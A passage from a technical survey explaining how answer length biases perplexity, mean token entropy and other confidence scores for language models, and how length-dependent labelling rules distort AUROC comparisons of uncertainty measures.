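| ASLEC-DROP | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| ASLEC-CASL | 30.8% | 80.0% |

Choosing by mean log-probability was much worse than choosing at random. The AIME figures are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, but the 14-point difference on MATH500 is hard to attribute to noise. Averaged across four trained models and two sets of problems, ASLEC-DROP beat the local score by 6.3 points and ASLEC-CASL by 9.1.

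Another comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from removing a harmful preference, not from identifying good solutions. The researchers reversed ASLEC-CASL and trained on the solutions with the lowest corrected scores. This did worse than training on the highest (77.4% against 80.0% on MATH500), but it still beat selection by the uncorrected mean for all four trained models on all four mathematics tests.

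Wang, Miao and colleagues also conclude that total length matters far less than step length, because its coefficient was nearly zero when they added it to the regression. That test can't settle the question, because the regression already contains F, R and L/n, which together determine M exactly and leave almost nothing for total length to explain. If later tokens are easier to predict, R already includes that effect. Better evidence is that also correcting for total length lowered the MATH500 score from 80.0% to 78.6%.

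### Repetition

Repeated text is an extreme case of easily predicted tokens, because once a phrase has appeared, a model can predict its next appearance by copying. Hu and colleagues found that the more often a five-token sequence appeared in newly added context, the more the surprisal of its last token tended to fall, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats, then repeats itself for 400 tokens at 0.01 nats each. The mean negative log-probability drops from 0.5 to 0.108 nats, and the perplexity from 1.65 to 1.11. The repetition makes the answer worse, but both measures make the model look much more confident.

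#### Mirostat

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem in GPT-2, an early language model, mostly using the version with 117 million parameters. It compared two ways of limiting which tokens can be sampled. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

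"Mirostat: A Neural Text Decoding Algorithm that Directly Controls Perplexity" reports how average surprisal per token changed with length in 900-token continuations of one passage, generated with top-k and top-p sampling. With small k or p, the average fell as the text grew and became repetitive (the "boredom trap"). With large k or p, the average rose as the text grew and became incoherent (the "confusion trap"). At intermediate settings it levelled off, as it did for the human-written continuation. The usual bias towards long text can therefore reverse when the sampling settings allow too many improbable tokens.

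In one example, GPT-2 continued a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. With p = 0.4, it soon began repeating a sentence about Turing's work on a cipher, and the 200 tokens averaged 1.47 bits each, a perplexity of 2.8. The human continuation averaged 5.29 bits, a perplexity of 39. With p = 1, which excludes no tokens, the output was close to nonsense and averaged 6.34 bits, a perplexity of 81.

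In GPT-2's output, the share of repeated tokens fell almost linearly as the average surprisal per token rose, and the relationship was nearly the same for every sampling method tested. Low perplexity was therefore a fairly reliable sign of repetition.

The Mirostat algorithm keeps the average surprisal (negative log probability) of generated tokens near a chosen target. After each token, it compares that token's surprisal with the target, then allows more or fewer candidates for the next one. This kept perplexity steady over long texts. When 43 people rated 300-token samples, those averaging 3 bits per token (a perplexity of 8) scored best for fluency, coherence and overall quality. Samples at 4 and 5 bits scored lower, but so did samples at 2.5 bits, so below some point lower perplexity went with worse writing.

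GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and its larger version repeated itself slightly less at the same average surprisal. The traps may therefore begin at different settings in current models. But the arithmetic applies to any model that can predict repeated text.

#### Nonsense with a good perplexity

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that text written without a language model can have a low perplexity. The paper is about diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at once instead of producing text from left to right. The exact probability of a text under such a model is usually too hard to compute, so researchers score its output with a separate model, typically GPT-2 Large, and call the result generative perplexity.

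Let G be the generator's distribution over texts of L tokens and R the scoring model's distribution. Then

ln(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + KL(G‖R)] / L

Here H(G) is the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of its variety, and KL(G‖R) measures how far that output departs from what the scoring model R predicts. Reducing either term can lower the score, so a generator can score better by becoming less varied. The best possible generator by this measure always produces the text with the highest probability under R, and it scores better than a generator that reproduces R perfectly.

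Franca and Tong tested this with four simple programs that use only counts of common tokens and phrases. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency until it reaches the length limit. Another draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common, then repeats that sequence once. The table compares the programs' output with real web text and the output of two trained models, all at 1,024 tokens. Token variety is the entropy of the token frequencies within a text, a standard check for repetition.

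| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Token variety |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| 400 common tokens in a cycle | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| 512 random tokens, written twice | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Common five-token phrases at random | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Random draws from 64 common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 |

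The cycle of 400 tokens is gibberish, but its perplexity is close to that of real text and better than that of either trained model. On a collection of shorter texts, a list of 64 common tokens written twice scored 29.4, far better than real text, which scored 56.9.

The program that writes everything twice is an example. If the scoring model predicted the copy with certainty, doubling the text would halve the mean negative log-probability per token and reduce the perplexity to its square root. A score of 40.8 for the whole text would then mean a perplexity of about 1,660 for the first half. The random tokens are about as unpredictable to the scoring model as one would expect, but the copy lowers the average.

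The check for repetition misses this because it measures how evenly a text uses its tokens and ignores their order. A cycle of 400 different tokens uses them almost equally, so it scores higher than real text. The check does catch a program that keeps drawing from a small set of tokens, as the last row shows.

These programs write text that a chatbot would hardly ever produce, and GPT-2 Large is an old model scoring text it did not generate. The result therefore does not estimate how often repetition makes confidence scores misleading in practice. The nonsense is also not hard to recognise. When Franca and Tong had four language models compare samples directly, three ranked all four programs below every trained model.

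## How question difficulty and sampling noise can reverse the bias

Several studies of reasoning models report that longer answers have higher mean token entropy, the opposite of what we would expect if easy tokens dilute the average. Hard questions tend to get long, uncertain answers, so length and entropy can rise together across a mixed set of questions even if the longer of any two answers to the same question has the lower mean entropy.

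### Splitting the trend into two parts

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Let n be the length of an answer, H̄ its mean token entropy and q the question. The covariance over a whole set of answers is the sum of two terms:

Cov(n, H̄) = E[Cov(n, H̄ | q)] + Cov(E[n | q], E[H̄ | q])

The first term, the within-question part, is the covariance between length and entropy among answers to the same question, averaged over questions. The second, the across-question part, is the covariance after replacing each answer's length and entropy with the averages for its question, so it reflects only differences between questions.

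Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one twice each:

| Question | Tokens in the answer | Mean token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.20 |
| Easy | 100 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 400 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 800 | 0.45 |

The answers to the easy question average 75 tokens and 0.175 nats. Each answer is 25 tokens from the average length and 0.025 nats from the average in nats, in the opposite direction, so the covariance is −25 × 0.025 = −0.625. For the hard question, the covariance is −200 × 0.025 = −5. The within-question part is the average of the two covariances, about −2.8.

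The across-question part is much larger. Each question's average length and average entropy differ from the overall averages by 262.5 tokens and 0.15 nats, this time in the same direction, so this part is 262.5 × 0.15 = +39.4. The total is +36.6. The correlation between length and entropy is therefore +0.80 across all four answers, even though it is −1 within each question.

The same score can therefore favour long answers in one use and short answers in another. A best-of-N system that keeps the answer with the lowest mean token entropy would choose the 100-token and 800-token answers, the longer of each pair. A system that withholds answers above 0.3 nats would release only the two shortest. Withholding the longer answers may be justified, since the model is probably more likely to get the hard question wrong.

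### Difficulty as a shared cause

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* tested whether difficulty correlates with both length and entropy, using 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. It measured a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. Averaged over eight models, the rank correlation between difficulty and solution length was 0.573 on HARP and 0.489 on E2H-AMC. The correlation between difficulty and mean token entropy was weaker, at 0.236 and 0.262.

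These figures support difficulty as a shared cause of length and entropy, but a weak one. In a simple linear model where difficulty is the only link between the two, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with difficulty, about 0.14 on HARP and 0.13 on E2H-AMC. The true link could be stronger, because the error rate of seven other models is only a rough measure of difficulty. Even so, a strong positive correlation between length and entropy would probably need an additional cause.

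In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small reasoning models, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). They measured how easy each question was by the share of answers that were correct. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, perplexity fell steadily as questions got easier. In the fourth, it was lower on questions the model never solved than on those it solved a fifth of the time, which suggests overconfidence on the hardest questions.

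Harder questions got longer answers even when every answer was correct. DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview averaged 1,691 tokens on the MATH questions that both models always solved, and 2,833 on those that only it always solved. But in three of the four combinations, answers were shorter on the hardest questions, which the model never solved, than on those it sometimes solved. The 8,000-token limit may have contributed to this, but Su and colleagues think the models sometimes fail to recognise that a question is too hard for them.

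### The PEAR measurements

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, compared mean token entropy with response length for a range of reasoning models, including Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used four mathematics benchmarks and found that average entropy rose with length across all the model families. They present this as a chart without a correlation coefficient, but they do give the average length and accuracy of three of the models:

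| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,496 tokens (86.0%) | 2,634 (94.7%) | 2,335 (96.1%) |
| MATH500 | 3,620 (75.0%) | 5,795 (85.4%) | 5,532 (86.6%) |
| AMC23 | 5,253 (70.0%) | 9,234 (87.5%) | 8,161 (90.0%) |
| AIME24 | 8,843 (26.7%) | 16,792 (56.7%) | 14,977 (63.3%) |

All three models wrote about six times as many tokens on AIME24, the hardest benchmark, as on GSM8K, the easiest. (The Qwen3-4B figure for AIME24 is slightly above the stated limit of 16,384 tokens, so it may contain an error.)

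Each point in the chart is an average over many questions, so the chart compares models and benchmarks rather than answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues note that the pattern is especially clear among models of different sizes in the same series. Differences between models add another term to the covariance, since one model may write longer and less predictable text than another for reasons unrelated to the questions. These averages can't show whether a longer answer to a given question is more uncertain, although Huang and colleagues call the relationship a fundamental property of large reasoning models.

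Their other results suggest that it might be. Entropy was much higher in the models' thinking than in their final answers, so more thinking raises the average by increasing the share of high-entropy text. If the thinking averages 0.4 nats per token and a 300-token final answer averages 0.1, the mean over the whole response is 0.31 nats per token with 700 tokens of thinking and 0.37 with 2,700.

Huang and colleagues also trained the three models with a reward that penalised correct responses when entropy was higher in the thinking than in the final answer. Responses became 38% to 59% shorter, compared with 8% to 12% when the reward depended only on correctness, and no model's average accuracy fell by a full percentage point. The training method, GRPO, compares responses to the same question, so this reward should have favoured longer responses if they usually had lower entropy in their thinking.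 The evidence is indirect, though, because training also changes how the model writes.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also links longer responses to lower confidence. In five reasoning models, a measure of token confidence called TokenProbe had a correlation of −0.227 to −0.415 with response length. The study interprets this as a sign that most of the extra tokens in long responses are low-confidence. But a single correlation per model does not show how much of the effect comes from harder questions.

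### Comparing answers to the same question

A direct test has to hold the question fixed. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, using 100 prompts for each of four tasks. They sampled 100 responses per prompt, calculated the correlation between length and mean token entropy for each prompt, and averaged the correlations. They tested three model families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and turned off thinking mode in Qwen3, the only family that has it.

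| Task | Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Base | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| | Instruction-trained | +0.09 | +0.38 | +0.23 |
| Coding | Base | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| | Instruction-trained | +0.61 | +0.26 | +0.40 |
| Sentence completion | Base | +0.06 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| | Instruction-trained | +0.52 | −0.29 | +0.15 |
| Story writing | Base | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
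| | Instruction-trained | +0.16 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

For the base models, 11 of the 12 correlations are negative, as dilution predicts, but for the instruction-trained models, 9 of the 12 are positive. Question difficulty can't explain the positive ones, because each correlation is calculated across responses to a single prompt. Averaged scores are therefore much less consistently biased toward long answers in instruction-trained models, which are the ones most people use.

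Long answers can have higher average uncertainty than short ones, even though uncertainty usually falls over the course of an answer. An answer may be long because the model's uncertainty was high from the start, and its average entropy can remain higher than that of a short answer even as its entropy declines.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the change to mean that instruction-trained models keep adding information in long responses, whereas base models become redundant. They do not identify the mechanism. Instruction-trained models may have a standard way of answering many prompts, and longer responses may often begin by departing from it at an uncertain token. On coding tasks, the instruction-trained Gemma model was so predictable that its average entropy corresponded to only 1.04 equally likely choices per token. With so little variation, a few unusual responses could determine the sign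 of the correlation.

Difficulty can also change whether correct answers tend to be shorter or longer than incorrect ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, studied reasoning models that work with both text and images. On easy problems, correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones and had fewer high-entropy tokens, while on hard problems they were longer and had more. Choosing the answer with the fewest high-entropy tokens would therefore tend to help on easy problems and hurt on hard ones. However, these findings are about token counts, and a longer answer can contain more high-entropy tokens without having higher average entropy.

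### Changing only the length

Even answers to the same question differ in content as well as length. *U-Space* isolates the effect of length by adding text that should not affect the answer. The researchers asked Gemma 4 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning section. They then filled the reasoning section with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, followed by the same answer. They tested 100 lengths and checked each time that the original answer was still the model's most probable continuation.

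The summed negative log-probability rose with the length of the filler. The mean negative log-probability and mean token entropy fell towards the values for the counting sequence itself. Suppose the answer is a single token that costs 0.5 nats and each filler token costs 0.001:

| Filler tokens | Summed cost (nats) | Mean cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.101 |
| 20,000 | 20.5 | 0.00103 |

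The model looks 41 times as uncertain at the end as at the start when measured by the sum, and almost certain when measured by the mean, although nothing about the answer has changed. Each filler token adds a positive amount to the sum and reduces the answer's weight in the mean.

Other measures changed according to how they combined token scores. TokUR estimates each token's uncertainty by slightly perturbing the model's weights and adds up the estimates, so it rose like the sum. Self-certainty and DeepConf average over tokens, so they moved towards their values on the filler tokens. A score based only on the probability of the first generated token stayed nearly constant.

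The experiment clearly shows the effect of aggregation, but not the direction of the bias in ordinary reasoning. The filler was counting, which is about as predictable as text can be. Filler that was harder to predict than the answer would have raised the mean. Ordinary reasoning also affects the answer, so a change in the score may reflect a real change in confidence.

### Noise in short answers

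Chance also affects which answers have the best averages, because an average over few tokens varies more than one over many. If token log-probabilities are independent with standard deviation σ, their mean over n tokens has standard deviation σ/√n. With σ = 1 nat, this is 0.20 nats for a 25-token answer and 0.05 nats for a 400-token answer.

Best-of-N selection turns this variation into a preference for short answers. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 short answers would beat the short-answer average by about 0.41 nats, while the best of 32 long answers would beat theirs by only 0.10. If the pool contained 16 short and 16 long answers and both groups had the same true average, the selected answer would be short more than 99% of the time.

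Short answers are also more likely to have the worst score, so a system that discards the least confident answers would discard mostly short ones.

Noise and dilution pull in opposite directions, and the balance depends on how many answers the system samples. Suppose dilution gives long answers a mean log-probability 0.20 nats higher than short ones:

| Answers of each length | Best short answer | Best long answer |
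|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| 32 | +0.41 | +0.30 |

Scores are measured relative to the average short answer. With four answers of each length, the best long answer usually scores better than the best short one, but with 32 of each, the order is usually reversed. Sampling more answers can therefore change which length is preferred without any change in the model.

The normal distribution exaggerates short answers' advantage when the model is very confident, because a mean log-probability can't rise above zero. If short answers average −0.3 nats, none can beat that average by 0.41 nats. But a short answer can still contain no hard-to-predict tokens by chance. If each token independently has a 5% chance of being hard to predict, a 25-token answer has a 28% chance of containing none, compared with about one in a billion for a 400-token answer.

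#### The equipartition result

The tokens of a real answer are not independent, since each one changes the predictions for the tokens after it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) show in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that part of the noise still shrinks with length. Like Yang and colleagues, they prove that the logarithm of perplexity converges to mean token entropy as a generated text gets longer. They call this an equipartition property, after a classical result in information theory.

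The proof concerns the gap between the two scores:

D = (1/n) × Σ (−ℓₜ − Hₜ)

Since the token entropy Hₜ is the average of −ℓₜ over all possible draws, each term in the sum has an expected value of zero whatever came before. This makes the terms uncorrelated, even though the tokens depend on each other, and the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. If the terms have an average variance of σ², then

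Var(D) = σ² / n

which is the same as for independent tokens. With σ at 1 nat, Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity strays far from its mean, limits the chance of a gap above 0.5 nats to 16% at 25 tokens and 1% at 400. The proof does require the probabilities of possible tokens to stay above some minimum, which Mudireddy and colleagues consider realistic.

Tests of this result used texts of up to 10,240 tokens, generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In every example, the log-perplexity stayed within two estimated standard deviations of the mean token entropy, including when the text became repetitive or ungrammatical.

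The result applies only when the model generated the text itself and the scores come from the distribution it sampled from. For a magazine article and a text by another model, the log-perplexity under Llama was several standard deviations above the mean token entropy. For passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, it was several standard deviations below, apparently because Llama had memorised them. A gap can also persist when a program samples from a sharpened distribution but computes the scores from the original one.

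#### Where independence fails

The proof does not show that the mean token entropy settles at a fixed value. One early choice can send an answer down an easy or a difficult path and change the entropy at every later position. Two long answers to the same question can then have very different mean token entropies, even though each answer's log-perplexity is close to its own mean.

The simple σ/√n calculation leaves out these differences between whole answers. Suppose they add a standard deviation of 0.20 nats that does not shrink with length. The combined standard deviation is then

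√(0.20² + σ²/n)

With σ at 1 nat, this standard deviation is 0.28 nats at 25 tokens and 0.21 at 400. The best of 32 answers would beat its group's average by about 0.59 nats among short answers and 0.43 among long ones. The advantage of short answers therefore falls from 0.31 nats to 0.16.

Dependence between neighbouring tokens increases the advantage of short answers. Chen and colleagues found that entropy averaged over four to eight tokens identified important points in the reasoning better than the entropy of single tokens, which suggests that uncertainty often lasts for several tokens. In an extreme case where tokens vary together in blocks of five, a 25-token answer has only five independent values and a 400-token answer has 80. The standard deviations rise to 0.45 and 0.11 nats, which widens the gap between them.

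Mean token entropy avoids the part of the noise that comes from which token happens to be sampled at each step. It nearly matches perplexity on long answers, but perplexity is usually noisier on short ones, so selecting by perplexity is more likely to favor a short answer that scores well by chance.

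## How length distorts tests of confidence measures

Researchers test a confidence measure by having a model answer questions, scoring each answer with the measure, and checking whether the more confident answers are more often correct. An automatic rule usually labels each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. If the rule's mistakes and the measure both depend on answer length, the measure can look much better or worse than it is.

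### AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio

AUROC is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that a measure puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives five answers:

| Answer | Uncertainty | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | no |
| D | 0.5 | yes |
| E | 0.9 | no |

Matching each of the three correct answers with each of the two incorrect ones gives six pairs. The correct answer has the lower uncertainty in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

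The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) imitates a system that abstains. It withholds the most uncertain answers first and tracks the average quality of the rest:

| Answers withheld | This measure | Perfect order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines the ratio in terms of the areas under these curves:

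PRR = (area for the measure − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

The summed gaps in the table give a score of 1.02 / 1.35 = 0.75. A perfect measure scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a measure that assigns higher uncertainty to good answers than to bad ones scores below 0. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* uses a slightly different curve, in which correct answers replace the withheld ones.

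Some studies, including *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), count only the first half of the curve because few real systems could withhold more than half of their answers. In the example, this cutoff would leave the first three rows and reduce the PRR to 0.39. Unlike AUROC, the PRR also works with graded quality scores, such as those for translations.

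An AUROC from a multiple-choice test is hard to compare with one from an open-ended test, because no measure can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy a, a random guess succeeds with probability c, and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, then it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. Althoubi shows that the AUROC then cannot exceed

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

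The first term is the share of correct answers that comes from knowledge, and the second is half the share that comes from lucky guesses. Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on a set of four-option science questions, which gives a ceiling of 0.735. This limit may partly explain why length predicted errors less well on Althoubi's multiple-choice benchmarks than on open-ended mathematics.

### How labelling errors change the ranking

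*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out how labeling mistakes affect the AUROC. Let A be the AUROC under the true labels, a the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect.

Take a random pair with one answer marked correct and one marked incorrect. Both labels are right with probability ab, and the measure then orders the pair properly with probability A. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the pair counts in the measure's favour with probability 1 − A. In the remaining cases the two answers are really both correct or both incorrect. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the score, such a pair is a coin toss. Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

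measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

The errors pull every measure's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. With a = b = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the better measure still scores higher, given enough data. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the same result for labels that flip at random with probability p when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. When one is more common than the other, the AUROC moves even closer to 0.5. If 90% of answers are correct and 10% of the labels flip, half of the answers marked incorrect are really correct, and a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.65.

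The argument fails when the labelling errors depend on something that also affects the score. Suppose the rule is more likely to pass confident answers than uncertain ones, even among answers that are equally right or wrong. Then all four kinds of pair count in the measure's favour more often than they should, and the measured AUROC is too high. If the rule is more likely to pass uncertain answers, the measured AUROC is too low. The error differs between measures, so their ranking can change.

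A hypothetical example shows that one kind of labelling error can distort a test of confidence measures. Half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are correct. The labelling rule wrongly rejects half of the long correct answers but makes no other mistakes. The test compares two measures, an informative one that is unrelated to length and one that simply treats short answers as confident.

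| Measure | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Informative measure | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Only one label in eight is wrong, but the worthless measure now ranks first. Collecting more answers would not correct the ranking, because the error is systematic.

### Why word-overlap rules penalise long answers

ROUGE-L, a common labelling rule, finds the longest series of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Most studies use F1, the harmonic mean of the two, and accept an answer if F1 is above a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. If an answer of n words contains the whole r-word reference, then

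F1 = 2r / (n + r)

If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails even at the lower threshold of 0.3. With a one-word reference, an answer longer than five words can't pass at 0.3, and an answer longer than three words can't pass at 0.5.

Changing the threshold therefore changes how short an answer must be to count as correct. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues tested several measures on trivia answers by GPT-3.5-turbo. The summed log-probability looked worse than the other measures when the ROUGE-L threshold was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8. One would expect this pattern from a shared length bias, because very high thresholds accept almost only answers about as short as the reference, and the sum also favours short answers.

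Some rules for scoring answers also fail on very short text. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used implementations of ROUGE-2 return zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and those of BLEU return zero if either has fewer than four. Most references in their question-answering datasets have one or two words, so using BLEU would mark nearly every answer wrong.

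ROUGE-L recall avoids the penalty because it ignores the length of the answer, but an answer that lists several candidates can pass if one of them is right.

### The experiment by Santilli and colleagues

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using eight uncertainty methods, seven labelling rules, four question-answering datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters. The rules used word overlap, similarity between embeddings (numerical representations of the texts), or judgement by another language model. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so correct answers were much longer than references of one or two words.

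Changing only the labelling rule changed the ranking of the methods. Whole-answer probability, perplexity, and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations moved the most. Answer length alone, in tokens or characters, was competitive under the word-overlap and embedding rules but ranked last under the model judges.

Four people labelled each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to find out which rules to trust. The model judges' verdicts matched the human labels best, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. These rules also ranked the uncertainty methods more consistently. For answers on which all four people agreed, ROUGE-L F1 fell as answers got longer, whereas AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts, separated right answers from wrong ones at every length.

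Several of the uncertainty methods correlated significantly with length, some positively and some negatively. The probability of a whole answer is biased towards short answers, and some versions of entropy over several samples inherit this bias. *LM-Polygraph* had ranked whole-answer probability highly, but Santilli and colleagues think its labelling rules may have inflated the result.

### Length is not the only shared cause

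*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the correlation between length and six uncertainty measures for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It also compared each measure's AUROC under ROUGE-L and under a GPT-4o-mini judge. The table gives Mistral's AUROC averaged over three datasets. The last three measures use the model's internal activations.

| Measure | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, judge |
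|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

EigenScore and eRank fit the theory well. Both give long answers high uncertainty scores, ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, and their AUROC falls by about 0.16 when the judge replaces ROUGE-L. Perplexity fits less well. For Mistral, it tends to be lower for longer answers, so ROUGE-L should have understated its AUROC, yet its AUROC fell even more than EigenScore's under the judge. For Llama, perplexity rises strongly with length, so its AUROC should have fallen too, but the average barely changed (0.715 under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under the judge).

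Length therefore can't explain all of the inflation. Another possible cause that Santilli and colleagues mention is rare words, which could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference.

The two studies' results for length itself also differ. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral under the judge, compared with 0.635 for perplexity, and the average length of several sampled answers reached 0.713. In the experiment by Santilli and colleagues, length came last under judges. One possible reason is that answers the GPT-4o-mini judge classed as refusals counted as incorrect, and a model that declines to answer often explains itself at length. Santilli and colleagues also asked for a single sentence, which leaves less variation in length for a measure to use.

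### Model judges and their limits

Santilli and colleagues recommend using model judges where possible, but only after checking them against human judgments on the same task. Their evidence covers question answering with a single accepted answer, and a judge may do worse on summaries or translations. Results can also depend on the judge and prompt, and running a judge takes far more computation than counting shared words. They are most concerned about using the same model as the judge and in the uncertainty method, because the judge's errors could then correlate with the uncertainty scores.

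Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much researchers can improve an uncertainty measure's ranking through their choice of labelling rule. They counted how often each measure ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several judges and then with the rule most favourable to that measure.

| Measure | Averaged judges | Most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
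| Lowest token log-probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Summed log-probability, greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |

A researcher who tried several rules and reported the best one could make almost any of these measures look competitive.

They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging them. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Labelling all their data this way cost about $40. Averaging removes the quirks of individual judges, but not a preference for short or long answers that all the judges share.

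Tasks that a program can mark exactly avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with formal constraints. They also tested whether uncertainty rises for unanswerable questions and for questions about a passage whose words they had shuffled. They combined the results using chess Elo ratings, counting each comparison of two measures on one model and dataset as a game. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one of winning a comparison.

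Dividing by length made measures worse in nearly every setting except the shuffled passages. This supports the view of Aichberger and colleagues that the summed log-probability is the better measure of uncertainty. But the sum also depends on the answer's length, which itself predicted errors well in these tests, so dividing by length may have made the measures worse simply by discarding that information.

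Length can affect marking even when the marking is exact. Althoubi's program counted an answer as wrong if it could not match the answer to one of the options, and these unmatched answers were longer than average, especially those from Gemma models. This makes length look somewhat more useful as a confidence measure on the multiple-choice tests, but it cannot affect the results on open-ended mathematics.

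### Checks for length effects

The simplest check is to report the AUROC of length alone on the same answers, which Althoubi recommends for every new measure. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers predicted errors on a mathematics benchmark with an AUROC of 0.807. But longer answers contain more of these words, and once Althoubi removed the effect of length by regression, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

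Length is hard to beat on other tasks too. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether models that read both images and text are more uncertain on questions where the image is the source of uncertainty. Answer length alone separated those questions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on three models, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. In *U-Space*, length alone reached 0.686 on reasoning traces, nearly matching a supervised method's 0.688.

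#### Comparing answers of similar length

A measure that outperforms length may still get part of its score from length, so it also helps to compare answers of similar length. *UMAS* (2026), which proposes an uncertainty measure for systems of several cooperating language models, divided the questions in each test into four groups by response length and computed the AUROC within each group. This lowered the AUROC of length alone from 0.663 to 0.560 and that of the new measure from 0.745 to 0.693. The new measure's lead over the best competitor shrank from 0.120 to 0.082. Perplexity was the only measure whose AUROC did not fall.

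The groups did not completely remove the effect of length, or length alone would have scored 0.5. Narrower groups would remove more of it but contain fewer answers. *VLM-UQBench* could compare answers of identical length because it capped them at 20 tokens. But a cap can also make the check impossible by leaving almost no variation in length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's responses on one dataset stopped at the 256-token limit.

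Another option is to predict correctness from length and see how much the new measure improves the prediction. *UMAS* did this with a regression that already included the summed log-probability and two kinds of length. Adding the new measure raised the AUROC by 0.041, and the gain was significant in 14 of 20 settings.

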